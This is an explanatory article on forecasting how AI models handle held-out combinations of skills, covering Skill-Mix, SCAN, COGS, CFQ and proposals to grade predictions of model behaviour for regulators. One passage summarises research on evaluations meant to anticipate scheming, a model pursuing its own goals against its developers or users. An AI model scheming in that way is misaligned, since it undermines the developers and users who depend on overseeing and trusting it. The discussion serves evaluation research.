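# Forecasting how AI models handle new combinations of familiar skills

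## What is a held-out combination test, and what counts as forecasting its result?

A held-out combination test measures whether an AI model can combine abilities it has so far used only separately. An evaluator tests the model on each ability alone, then sets tasks that require two or more at once, in combinations nobody has tested before. Researchers use such tests to study how neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections) handle material outside their training. The tests can also be used to check a person's claim to understand a model. The person looks at the model's results on the separate abilities and, before the combined tasks run, writes down a forecast of how it will do on them. A good forecast lends the claim some support, though people disagree about how much.

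### Twenty writing skills

For example, an evaluator might have a list of 20 writing skills that includes metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that draws attention away from the question) and modus ponens (the argument "if P then Q; P; hence Q"). The evaluator first scores a language model, a neural network that produces text, on each skill separately, with requests such as a sentence about gardening that contains a metaphor. The evaluator then tests combinations, such as a text about gardening with both a metaphor and a red herring. Twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The evaluator runs some of these, and the forecaster has to predict the results beforehand.

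This is a simplified version of a real test, *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023). *Skill-Mix* uses 101 language skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 topics such as sewing and duelling. The researchers drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a model for a text of at most k − 1 sentences that showed all k skills. A grader model gave one point for each skill and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, earned full marks on 94% of pairs, 68% of triples and 29% of sets of six, counting the best of three attempts. GPT-4 also graded these texts, which could have biased the scores, but the other grader gave a similar figure of 27% for sets of six. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat earned full marks on 28% of pairs and 2% of triples. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the figures don't show how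 well current models do.

In the example, "metaphor" is a *component skill* (sometimes called a "primitive"), an ability that the evaluator names and can test alone. Metaphor with red herring is a *held-out combination* if each skill has appeared before but the two have not appeared together. A *compositional split* divides the material so that every component appears in the first part and certain combinations appear only in the second. Here, the first part contains the single-skill tests and the second contains the pairs and triples. An evaluator could also move, say, 40 of the pairs into the first part to show the forecaster how some of the skills combine.

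Held out from what, though? Researchers who train a small network from scratch choose its training data and can keep a combination out of it. With a large language model somebody else has already done the training, on more text than anyone can check, and the best on offer is an estimate. Yu and colleagues made one for a harsher version of their test, without the commonest skills. They put the average skill in at most 1.44% of sentences, the average topic in at most 0.22%, and the training text at no more than 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently of one another (they checked this only for pairs), a given set of five skills plus a topic should turn up in that text about 0.07 times:

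0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of such sets. Even a model that had memorised every occurrence would succeed on only about 7%, so more than a third of GPT-4's successes must have been new combinations.

To test a forecaster, it is enough that nobody has run the model on the combination, or told the forecaster the result, before the forecast is submitted. A pair of skills that occurs together a thousand times in the training text can still be a fair test of the forecaster, though the model's success on it isn't evidence that the model recombined anything.

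### Systematicity

The interest in recombination comes from a debate about the human mind. In the 1980s, connectionists proposed to explain thinking with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections, much like today's neural networks. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that human abilities show *systematicity*, which means that whoever can handle some combinations of known parts can also handle the related ones. For example, no native speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. A person who had learnt English by memorising an enormous phrase book could well have such gaps, because one can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by the inner structure of thoughts. On their account, the two thoughts about John and the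 girl are made of the same parts, so people who can think one can think the other. If thoughts had no parts, this connection would be unexplained. They concluded that the mind works on structured symbols, and that a connectionist network could at most be the machinery on which those symbols run.

That left connectionists with a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* summarizes. If they failed to explain systematicity, their theory of mind was inadequate, but if they explained it by building structured symbols into the network, they no longer had a rival theory. Others attacked the argument itself. *Fodor and Pylyshyn on connectionism*, for example, holds that the step from systematic abilities to symbolic architecture is an invalid inference to the best explanation.

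Experimenters could study the claim about behaviour without settling the dispute over architecture. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, began with the example that a person who learns the invented verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice". They built the SCAN benchmark to test whether networks do the same, and other benchmarks such as COGS followed. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, spelled out the condition for such a test. The training data must contain both *a* and *b* but never in the same context, and the combination *a b* must be plausible given the rest of the data.

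Systematicity would justify a forecaster in extrapolating from tested pairs of skills to untested ones. Suppose a model can combine metaphor with red herring, and self-serving bias with modus ponens. If it is systematic, those successes are a reason to expect that it can also combine metaphor with modus ponens. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind made up of unrelated abilities "punctate". If a model were punctate, its results on the tested pairs would be no guide to its results on the untested ones. Real models presumably fall somewhere between the two.

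### Chan's prediction evaluation

The proposal to grade people on such forecasts comes from AI governance. Developers evaluate a model before release, but users will put it in far more situations than any evaluator can, and it is often unclear how far the results carry over. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan suggested testing how well evaluators can judge this. In a *prediction evaluation*, someone sees a model's results on initial evaluations and must predict its results on others without running them.

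His worked example is a developer who needs a regulator's licence to release a model. The developer submits the model together with its initial evaluations. The regulator uses these to build a second set, the test evaluations, and puts the developer in a monitored environment where it cannot run them on the model. The regulator then describes the test evaluations in detail, and the developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each one. Either party can then run the tests, and a judge compares the predictions with the outcomes. If the developer runs them, somebody has to check that it reports the results honestly. For the 20 writing skills, the developer would submit 20 scores, the regulator would draw perhaps 100 of the 1,330 pairs and triples, and the developer would write down a prediction for each.

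The exercise depends on keeping the developer from running the test items. A developer that runs the 100 combinations first will forecast all or nearly all of the results correctly, but this will show only that it can run its own model. Chan expects the temptation to be strongest when a licence depends on the result and weaker when a company tests itself. Besides an outright ban, he lists softer limits. The administrator can describe the tests only in outline, describe only some of them, withhold part of the initial results, or limit time, computing power and access to the model. He warns that if the limits are too strict, nobody could predict even a well-understood model.

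For combinations, the ban has to cover the combination itself, whatever the topic or wording, and not just the exact test items. If the test combines metaphor with red herring on the topic of gardening, a developer who runs the same combination on sewing has effectively run the test. Stricter procedures also fix the forecast before anyone draws the items, so that neither side can adjust afterwards.

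Counting correct answers is not enough to grade a forecaster. Chan treats accuracy close to 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding, which works if the model passes about half the tests. But if it passes 90 of 100, a developer can score 90% by always answering "yes", without understanding the model. Chan also mentions a standard that handles this better, which is that the forecaster should beat a control group that has only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. For combinations, the control group should probably also get the single-skill scores and a simple rule for combining them. Chan adds that the direction of an error matters, because underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it. But a regulator who punishes only underestimates encourages developers to exaggerate, so he suggests that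 the judge also look at the reasoning behind the forecasts.

He himself raises the objection that a developer unsure how its results generalise could just run more evaluations instead of predicting. For 20 skills this is hard to answer, because 1,330 short texts are easy to produce and grade, and anyone who wants the results should run the tests. Prediction is useful for longer lists, which have too many combinations to test. The 101 skills of Skill-Mix make about 79 million sets of five, even before multiplying by 100 topics, and a model in use will also meet combinations of skills that nobody has listed.

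### Why combinations suit the purpose

The test evaluations have to differ from the initial ones, or there is little to forecast. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that statistics are enough to predict performance on further tasks from the same set: a model that answers 60% of a random sample of questions correctly will answer about 60% of the rest correctly. It is far less clear how well a capability in one context predicts capability in another. Chan suggests several ways to make the test evaluations different, including more varied inputs, other tools, an environment that reacts differently, or new tasks, such as a different set of chemical weapons in a test of whether a model could help to make them. He does not list combinations of separately tested skills, but they are also a good option.

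Because the evaluator already has a score for each skill, a failure on a combination is easier to interpret. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) took LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a small model even then, and trained it further on about 4,000 texts that each showed a single skill. On literary and rhetorical skills, its rate of full marks for one skill at a time rose from 52% to 87%, but its rate for pairs of those skills went from 17% to 15%. The model had improved at the separate skills, so the problem must have been in combining them. The part of a combination's success or failure that results on the separate skills don't account for is called *interaction*. On the other skills in the list, such as reasoning and common sense, the same training raised the rate for pairs from 28% to 43%, so interaction differs between kinds of skill.

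Another advantage is that evaluators can draw new combinations for every test, because the number of combinations of k skills grows roughly as the k-th power of the number of skills. But Yu and colleagues calculate that a fairly modest number of random prompts reveals the entire list of skills, and in their preliminary trials, training on such prompts raised scores somewhat. They therefore published only a tenth of their skills and topics.

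The evaluator can also say exactly what has changed between the two sets. Longer inputs are also easy to define, and Hupkes and colleagues test them separately, under the name "productivity". But a model may fail on a very long input because it lost track of its position, even if it had no trouble combining the parts. With new subject matter, such as Chan's second set of chemical weapons, the evaluator may have no score for the new parts, and a failure may come from missing knowledge.

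Even combination tests don't perfectly isolate the effect of combining skills. Skill-Mix allows one sentence for a single skill and one sentence for a pair, so some of the drop in performance from one skill to two may come from having less room for each skill. Zhao and colleagues also suspect that two rhetorical skills are easier to combine than a rhetorical and a logical one, in which case the average score depends on which pairs the evaluator draws.

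### The average, the failures and the wrong answers

Suppose the model passes 114 of the 190 pairs, or 60%. A forecaster who predicted 60% got the average right, which is useful for comparing models, but may still have no idea which 76 pairs fail.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates the gap with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same expected performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so one measurement is enough to predict each system's failures. Two more systems require both measurements. For the last two, a simple function of winding and fog doesn't predict the failures. The average doesn't help a passenger on a foggy mountain road work out which of the six is driving.

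Forecasting which combinations fail means giving each one a probability, and a common way to grade these is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of success and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the average and writes 0.6 beside all 190 pairs gets

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

and a forecaster who knows which pairs fail has to come in below that. Zero may be out of reach. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and if a model succeeds on a given pair in 70% of attempts, the best possible forecast for one attempt is 0.7, with an expected score of 0.21. To tell an ignorant forecaster from an erratic model, the evaluator has to run each combination several times.

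Forecasting what the wrong answers will be is harder still. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the model had to use modus ponens, a red herring and a metaphor in two sentences about sewing. The grader found the red herring and the metaphor but no modus ponens. "It will fail" would have been a correct forecast, and so would the riskier "It will drop the modus ponens and keep the other two." Somebody could have named every set GPT-4 would fail and still have wrongly expected gibberish. GPT-4 got full marks on only 29% of the sets of six skills, but its failures were mostly near misses. On average it earned 84% of the points for the skills themselves, about five out of six.

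Some wrong answers may follow no pattern. Hupkes and colleagues mention an experiment in which convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, recombined words better than earlier networks had, but made unsystematic errors. In such cases, a forecaster can do little more than predict how often errors will occur.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives priority to forecasting success or safety. It regards anticipating every step of a system's behaviour as impractical and perhaps not even desirable, since people want these systems to produce things that people could not have produced themselves. That priority seems right for deciding whether to get into a self-driving car, but less so for deciding between two accounts of how a model works, because both may imply that the model will fail to combine metaphor with modus ponens and differ only about what it will write instead.

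### From scores or from internals

A forecaster can make any of these forecasts in two ways. A *behavioural forecast* uses only the model's inputs, outputs and scores. For example, if the forecaster has seen ten pairs that include modus ponens, and the model failed seven of them, then "most of the other nine will fail" is a behavioural forecast. A forecast that a statistical program makes from thousands of past results is also behavioural. On this definition, a forecast that relies on the model's stated confidence is behavioural too, because that statement is an output.

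A *mechanistic forecast* follows from a claim about how the model computes its answers internally. In a hypothetical case, a researcher traces how a model processes requests for metaphor and for irony, and concludes that both use the same limited internal channel, where the later request overwrites the earlier one. She can then predict that the model will follow either request alone but, given both, will leave out whichever the prompt named first. She needs no record of similar failures to make this prediction. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from systematic behaviour to inner structure. She argues in the opposite direction, so her forecast is only as reliable as her claim about that structure.

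There is some reason to doubt that scores alone are enough. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) looked back at tests of two abilities, reasoning about oneself and reasoning about what others know. The group had considered both necessary for scheming, which is a model's pursuit of its own goals against those of its developers or users. Across 22 models, scores on the ability tests predicted scores on scheming tests poorly to moderately, and the hard versions of the ability tests were useless or misleading. Apollo Research calls the analysis less rigorous than a paper and partly blames the tests. The hard ones often depended on a single odd insight, and the scheming tests measured what models are inclined to do as well as what they can do. Better tests of behaviour might have been enough, so the result doesn't show that anyone had to look inside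 the models.

The central question is whether a forecaster ever needs access to the network's internals. One could test this by giving two forecasters the same 20 single-skill scores and the same list of held-out pairs, but giving only one of them access to the internals. If the one with access does no better at predicting the average, which pairs fail, or what the model writes when it fails, then those forecasts did not need the internals, at least for that forecaster and that model.

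## How do SCAN, COGS and CFQ hold out combinations, and how did early networks score?

SCAN, COGS and CFQ, three benchmarks from 2017 to 2020, shaped how researchers test networks on new combinations. In each, a network learns to translate sentences into a formal notation. A program generates all the sentences from a list of rules, so the researchers know exactly which combinations the training data contain. The networks they first tested were small and learned only from the benchmark's own examples. Later systems have done much better on many of the same tests.

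### SCAN

SCAN is a toy language of movement commands. It has 13 words, and the network has to turn each command into a sequence of actions, of which there are six: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right). The grammar that Lake and Baroni wrote for it builds commands from the inside out:

- There are four plain verbs, "walk", "look", "run" and "jump". Each can take a direction, so "jump left" means LTURN JUMP. A fifth verb, "turn", always takes one, and "turn left" means just LTURN.
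- "Opposite" before the direction means two turns and then the action. "Around" means four turns, with the action after each.
- "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them, but never reach back across an "and" or an "after".
- "And" joins two commands. "After" also joins two, but the second one comes first in the output.

SCAN has four plain verbs and ten verb-direction pairs. Each pair can stand alone or take "opposite" or "around", so there are 4 + 3 × 10 = 34 phrases. Each phrase can occur once, twice or thrice, which makes 102 commands. Two of these can also be joined with "and" or "after", which brings the total to 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands.

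Take "look opposite left twice". "Look opposite left" gives LTURN LTURN LOOK, and "twice" repeats it:

LTURN LTURN LOOK LTURN LTURN LOOK

In "run left after jump around right", the jumping comes first. "Jump around right" gives RTURN JUMP four times over, and "run left" adds LTURN RUN:

RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP LTURN RUN

Someone who knows the rules can do this for any of the 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tested whether a network would learn the rules from examples. They trained 180 versions of the recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, and ran each version five times. They repeated this for several ways of splitting the commands into training and test data. The scores below are from the best version on each split, so they slightly overstate how well the networks did.

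In the random split, 80% of the commands went into training, and the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. When Lake and Baroni trained on only 4% of the commands, the network that had done best overall still got about 93% right, but with 1% (about 210 commands) it got only about 5%. The test commands in this split are not very new. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every phrase that the test commands joined with "and" or "after" also appeared in the training data, eight times on average, so only the pairing was new.

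In the length split, the training commands need at most 22 actions and the test commands need 24 to 48. The network that did best on this split scored 20.8%, and the one that did best across all the experiments scored 13.8%. To test whether the networks failed because they stopped too early, Lake and Baroni forced them to produce answers of the right length. This raised the first network's score to 60.2%, but the second's only to 23.6%.

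The other two splits are most similar to the "to dax" example. In the "jump" split, the training data contain "jump" on its own and all kinds of commands with the other verbs, but no commands that combine "jump" with other words. The test uses those combined commands, such as "jump twice". The "turn left" split does the same with "turn left". The best scores were 1.2% for "jump" and 90.3% for "turn left".

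The two splits would have looked the same to a forecaster with a list of component skills. The networks had mastered both phrases on their own, and they had seen "twice", "around" and the rest with many other verbs. Lake and Baroni explain the gap by the outputs. "Walk left" also produces an LTURN, so the networks had practised that action in many sequences, whereas JUMP had only occurred as a complete answer. Scores on the separate phrases don't show this difference. A forecaster could have found it in the training data, but would have had to know that it mattered.

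The few failures on "turn left" also followed an odd pattern. In a typical run of the overall best version of the network, all 45 errors were on commands that joined something to a plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". The network correctly executed "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni would have expected the errors to fall at random or on the longest commands. A forecast based on how a person would go wrong would have missed which commands failed, even though average accuracy was high.

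The networks may have failed on "jump" because they had no evidence that it is the same sort of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. They took the gradual increase as a sign that the network was not applying a rule, since a rule should work for all commands or for none.

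They also ran a small English-to-French translation experiment. They added the sentence "I am daxy" to the training data 1,000 times and then tested eight other sentences, such as "he is daxy" and "you are very daxy". The network translated one of the eight correctly. It translated all eight correctly when the word was "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions in the training data.

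### Familiar words in place of a new one

The "jump" split may not test combination. Lake and Baroni had compared the network's internal representations of different commands, on a scale where 1 means identical direction and 0 means unrelated. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73, but the command closest to "jump" scored only 0.15. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) took this as a reason to doubt the test, which Lake and Baroni had designed. The network had arguably seen too little of "jump" to learn the word, which is a different problem from failing to combine words it knows well.

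They therefore held out combinations whose individual words all occur in many commands. In each split, the training data included the matching commands with "left", and the network only had to handle "right" the same way. They used the version of the network that did best overall in the earlier work and again ran it five times.

| Held out of training | Still in training, for example | Accuracy (standard deviation) |
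|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4% (0.5) |
| any plain verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5% (8.1) |
| any plain verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.6% (17.7) |
| any plain verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.5% (2.7) |

The "around right" split answers the objection, because the network had seen both words many times, though never together after a plain verb, and still got almost every test command wrong. In one case it carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly but failed on "walk around right" alone, turning left once when it should have turned right.

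When Loula and colleagues added the commands with "look around right" to the training data, the network did almost perfectly on "jump around right". It could transfer the pattern from one verb to another but could not work it out from "around" and "right". A handful of examples was not enough. Accuracy reached about 70% with 64 extra commands and peaked with 512.

Loula and colleagues ordered the four splits by conjectured difficulty, and the table keeps their order. They were right about the easiest and the hardest but had the middle two reversed, as plain "right" turned out harder than "opposite right". The size of that gap is uncertain, because there were only five runs and their scores varied widely. Still, even researchers who knew the task and the network well did not fully predict which combinations would be hard for it.

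### COGS

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. With COGS, Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to real language. The network reads an English sentence and has to produce its logical form, a notation that spells out who did what to what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct answer is:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are the positions of the words, counted from zero, so x1 is a hedgehog, x2 is an eating event, and x4 is a cake. The agent is the one who eats, the theme is what gets eaten, and the asterisk stands for "the". An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

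The COGS test has 21 kinds of new combination, and 18 of them put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. For example, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in the training data, but the test uses it as an object in sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalisation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes it as learning to fill fixed templates.

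The remaining three kinds require structural generalisation, where the sentence structure itself is new. In one, the training data include sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where "the cake on the plate" follows the verb, but none with such a phrase as the subject, as in the test sentence "The cake on the table burned". The words, this type of phrase and subjects are all familiar from training. The other two kinds nest clauses or phrases 3 to 12 levels deep, compared with at most 2 in training.

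Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and two kinds of recurrent network, one that reads from left to right and one that reads in both directions. Each model had about 10 million adjustable numbers. On 3,000 test sentences drawn in the same way as the training sentences, all three got between 96% and 99% right. On the new combinations, the Transformer averaged 35%, the left-to-right network 32%, and the two-directional network 16%.

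These averages hide differences between kinds of combination and between training runs, both of which matter to a forecaster. The three structural kinds had scores at or near zero, so the Transformer must have averaged about 41% on the 18 lexical ones. Results also varied between runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 6 to 8 percentage points for the overall score, and accuracy on many single kinds varied much more. Two copies of the same design, with the same training data and practically the same ordinary test score, could thus differ in which combinations they handled, so forecasting one copy's behaviour would have required some information about that particular copy.

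The reasons for the zeros are also unclear. When a network failed on deep nesting, it had stopped too early in 90.3% of cases, so length was part of the problem. But in just 0.5% of cases, the output had the right structure and only the numbers were wrong. *ReCOGS* (2023) later argued that incidental details of the notation strongly affected scores, which would make COGS a poorer test of whether networks grasp meaning. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, blame the training data instead. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase, so a network has far more chances to learn that nouns are interchangeable than that phrases are.

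### CFQ

SCAN and COGS have hand-chosen gaps in their training data. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) sought a numerical measure of how new the combinations are in any given split. For this they built CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of about 239,000 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network has to translate each question into a database query.

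They call the rules that generate a question and its query *atoms*. There are 443. *Compounds* are combinations of rules that occur together in an example. A good test, in their view, has atoms that are equally common in the training and test data, and compounds that are as differently distributed as possible. To compare two distributions they use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

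Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test data. The coefficient is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Divergence is the coefficient subtracted from 1, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds:

atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁

Suppose there are only two question patterns, "Who …?" and "Did Nolan …?", and two verbs, "direct" and "produce". Half of the training questions are "Who directed …?" and half are "Did Nolan produce …?". The test has all four possible questions in equal shares. Each pattern and each verb makes up the same share of both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. Of the four compounds, two have a share of 0.5 in training and 0.25 in the test. The other two never occur in training and add nothing to the sum:

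C₀.₁ = 2 × 0.5^0.1 × 0.25^0.9 ≈ 0.54

The compound divergence is therefore about 0.46. If the test had only the two missing questions, it would be 1.

Because α is low for compounds, compound divergence depends more on whether a compound occurs in training at all than on how often it occurs. Suppose all four questions occur in training, the original two with a share of 45% each and the others with 5% each, and these shares are swapped in the test. The compound divergence is then only about 0.15, compared with 0.40 if α were 0.5.

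The calculation is more laborious in the real data because compounds can consist of many rules. Keysers and colleagues give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one, to avoid counting it twice. A program then assigns questions one at a time to the training or test data to approach a chosen compound divergence while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02. The highest compound divergence it reached was about 0.7, compared with only 0.06 when the same questions are split by length.

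On a random split of CFQ, a recurrent network, a Transformer and a variant called the Universal Transformer all got between 97% and 99% right. Accuracy fell as compound divergence rose, to between 15% and 19% at the maximum. On SCAN, split by the same method, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of around 0.2 and fell to between 1% and 6% at the maximum.

All three designs got some questions wrong in every run, including "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for film titles. In the training data, 1,432 questions of this form have two verbs and 909 have two objects, but none has both. A typical wrong query checked whether the director had directed both films and edited M0, but not whether he had edited M1. Leaving out a clause was the most common error overall.

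Some compounds in a high-divergence test occur in training too, but at a different frequency, so they are not strictly held-out combinations. Kim and Linzen also object that such a split need not correspond to any difference a linguist would recognise. In COGS, by contrast, the tested combinations never occur in training.

### A forecast made from the data alone

Compound divergence is a property of the data, so one can calculate it before any network has trained on them. One can then use the curve from earlier splits to forecast a network's accuracy on new combinations, without running that network or looking inside it.

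Compound divergence was a good predictor of accuracy by the standards of such forecasts. It accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the relationship also held for networks designed specifically to combine what they have learned. However, Keysers and colleagues fitted the relationship to scores they already had and did not write down predictions for new splits in advance.

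It also applies only to averages over many splits. CFQ's three maximum-divergence splits had almost the same compound divergence (0.69, 0.71 and 0.70). On the first, the networks scored between 29% and 37%. The average over all three was below 20%, so scores on the other two must have been around 10%. A forecaster who relied on divergence would have predicted the same score for all three and been far off on each. The networks also scored lower on the split by query length than its divergence implied, perhaps because long outputs are difficult for other reasons.

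In September 2026, Moisio and colleagues reported a more serious problem. They kept the test commands of a SCAN-like task fixed and added up to 90 made-up verbs that behave like "walk" to the training data, while keeping the amount of data about equal. The extra verbs made the training data less like the test data, which raised compound divergence. Accuracy on the held-out "jump" also rose, from almost nothing to a high level, with a correlation of 0.94 between divergence and accuracy. This is the reverse of the relationship that Keysers and colleagues had found. New phrase structures gave similar results.

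They might reply that the extra verbs are new atoms, and that they had recommended keeping atom divergence close to zero. That is a fair defence of the curve for splits made their way. But they also found that accuracy fell as compound divergence rose on older SCAN splits with uneven atoms, so they did expect the relationship to hold more widely. The most likely explanation is that divergence can rise for two reasons. Moving combinations out of the training data removes examples the network could learn from, while adding verbs gives it more evidence about how verbs behave, and the formula does not distinguish between these changes. A forecaster therefore needs to know how a split was made as well as its divergence.

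### What the authors concluded at the time

Lake and Baroni called the results on the random split and on "turn left" an important positive finding, but they believed current models lacked "the ability to extract systematic rules from the training data". They suspected, but had not tested, that people would have no trouble with the "jump" split. They inferred from the eight French sentences, which they described as preliminary, that models would also struggle with new words in larger data sets. This forecast went further than their evidence could support. They also suggested remedies, such as training a network on many tasks that share the same rules or giving it a separate memory for storing words, but left open whether any would work in general.

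Loula and colleagues similarly found the networks' abilities impressive but unsystematic, and asked which built-in assumptions would make the networks systematic without making them less general.

Kim and Linzen cautiously concluded that high accuracy on COGS was "beyond the capacity of models that we tested". Elsewhere they suggested that higher accuracy would require a stronger built-in preference for structure than Transformers and recurrent networks have. Their results gave this some support, since a Transformer five times as large did no better, and 100 training examples for each new word instead of one helped only with the lexical kinds of generalization. But all their networks were tiny by later standards, and none had been trained on any text other than COGS.

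Keysers and colleagues concluded that the designs they tested fail to generalise compositionally even with large amounts of training data. On CFQ, the gains from adding training examples levelled off at about 80,000, and they inferred that more data of the same kind "may not be sufficient". They thought one promising direction was to train a network on plain text in the language of the questions before showing it the translations.

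## Why did forecasts that neural networks cannot recombine what they know fail?

The papers that introduced SCAN, COGS and CFQ mostly described how their own networks performed, but their conclusions also served as forecasts, because if networks cannot extract rules from examples, the next network should fail on held-out combinations too. Between 2018 and 2023, however, researchers raised the scores on most of these tests from very low to above 90%, largely with standard networks. Each time, they had changed something the forecasts did not specify: the training procedure, the training examples, or how they presented the task to the model.

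### The training procedure

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) made the first correction in *Jump to better conclusions*; Baroni was one of SCAN's creators. They reran the experiments with attention, which lets a network look back at individual words of the command as it produces each action. They also ended training when accuracy on a reserved tenth of the training examples stopped improving (early stopping). Their best network scored 12.5% on the "jump" split, up from a previous best of 1.2%. That is still poor, but adding a few "jump" commands to the training data now helped much more. One added command raised the score to 58%, and eight raised it to 88%, about the level that the original network had needed 32 to reach.

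The French translations improved more. The new network translated about 71% of the "daxy" sentences correctly, whereas the old one got one in eight right. Lake and Baroni had based their forecast about larger data sets on this experiment, which they ran using a network without attention.

Bastings and colleagues also found that a high score on SCAN proves little. They removed the connection that feeds a network's previous action back into it. The altered networks still scored 100% on the random split and over 90% on "turn left", where they beat the intact ones. A network can apparently handle much of SCAN by converting the command piece by piece, in order. The researchers therefore reversed the task, so that the network reads the actions and produces a command. This requires keeping track of what it has already written, because four left turns can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left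 twice". On the random split of the reversed task, the altered networks scored only 51% to 61%, while the intact ones stayed above 99%. On the reversed "jump" split, no network scored above 0.3%. SCAN scores, whether low or high, therefore could not show whether networks can recombine what they know.

Early stopping, which was meant to improve results, was the main problem on COGS. Kim and Linzen had ended training when their networks stopped improving on ordinary sentences. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, turned off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else. The Transformer's accuracy on new combinations rose from 35% to 65%. A few more adjustments, such as scaling the numbers that represent words and positions differently, raised it to 81%.

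The network learnt to handle ordinary sentences long before it had finished learning to handle new combinations. In some runs, early stopping picked a version with less than half the accuracy on new combinations that the network would eventually have reached. Three versions of the network, each scaling its numbers differently, all scored 100% on ordinary sentences but 62%, 78% and 80% on new combinations, so a forecaster who had only the ordinary scores could not have told them apart. The original set-up's accuracy also dropped to 2.5% with a different random seed.

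The gain on COGS may have come entirely from sentences that put familiar words into familiar structures. The 18 kinds of sentence that do this make up about 86% of the test, so a network can score 81% and still fail every sentence with a new structure.

The standard Transformer failed on SCAN's length split partly because it labels each word with its absolute position, and so learns that answers end by a certain point. Csordás and colleagues instead used relative positions, which encode how far apart two words are. When they trained on commands of up to 26 actions, a Transformer variant with relative positions got every longer command right, while the same variant with absolute positions got 21%. At the original limit of 22 actions, the variant with relative positions got only 20% right. About 80% of the test commands at that limit require combinations that never occur in training, so the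 network had to do more than produce longer answers.

On CFQ, average accuracy across the three splits with maximum compound divergence rose only from 19% to 20%. The researchers also had no separate set of new combinations for tuning, so they had to compare settings on the test itself. They acknowledge that this is a risk, and their best scores may be slightly too high as a result.

### More verbs

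Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, suspected that the three other plain verbs in the "jump" split were too few to learn the rule from. They added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" that follow the same rules, and removed other examples so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only once, on its own, and the test stayed the same. As the number of verbs rose, standard networks went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores. With enough verbs, a Transformer needed only about 2,000 training commands, less than a fifth of the original number. When the researchers held out ten verbs at once, the best Transformer got 94.5% of the new commands right.

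To find out why, the researchers measured how far the networks' *embedding* of "jump" lay from those of the other verbs. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word, which it adjusts during training. On all three measures of distance they used, "jump" moved closer to the other verbs as the number of verbs grew. This would explain the improvement, because a network that represents "jump" much like "walk" will probably treat the two words similarly. It also fits Lake and Baroni's earlier observation that their network had represented "jump" unlike any other command.

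Distances alone don't show that the embedding caused the success, and Patel and colleagues call the embedding only a possible reason. Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then trained it further on the original SCAN data. It did very badly on "jump" when they let all of its connections change in the second stage, but almost perfectly when they froze everything except the embeddings and the output layer. The frozen part evidently contained rules that worked for "jump" once the network had a suitable representation of the word.

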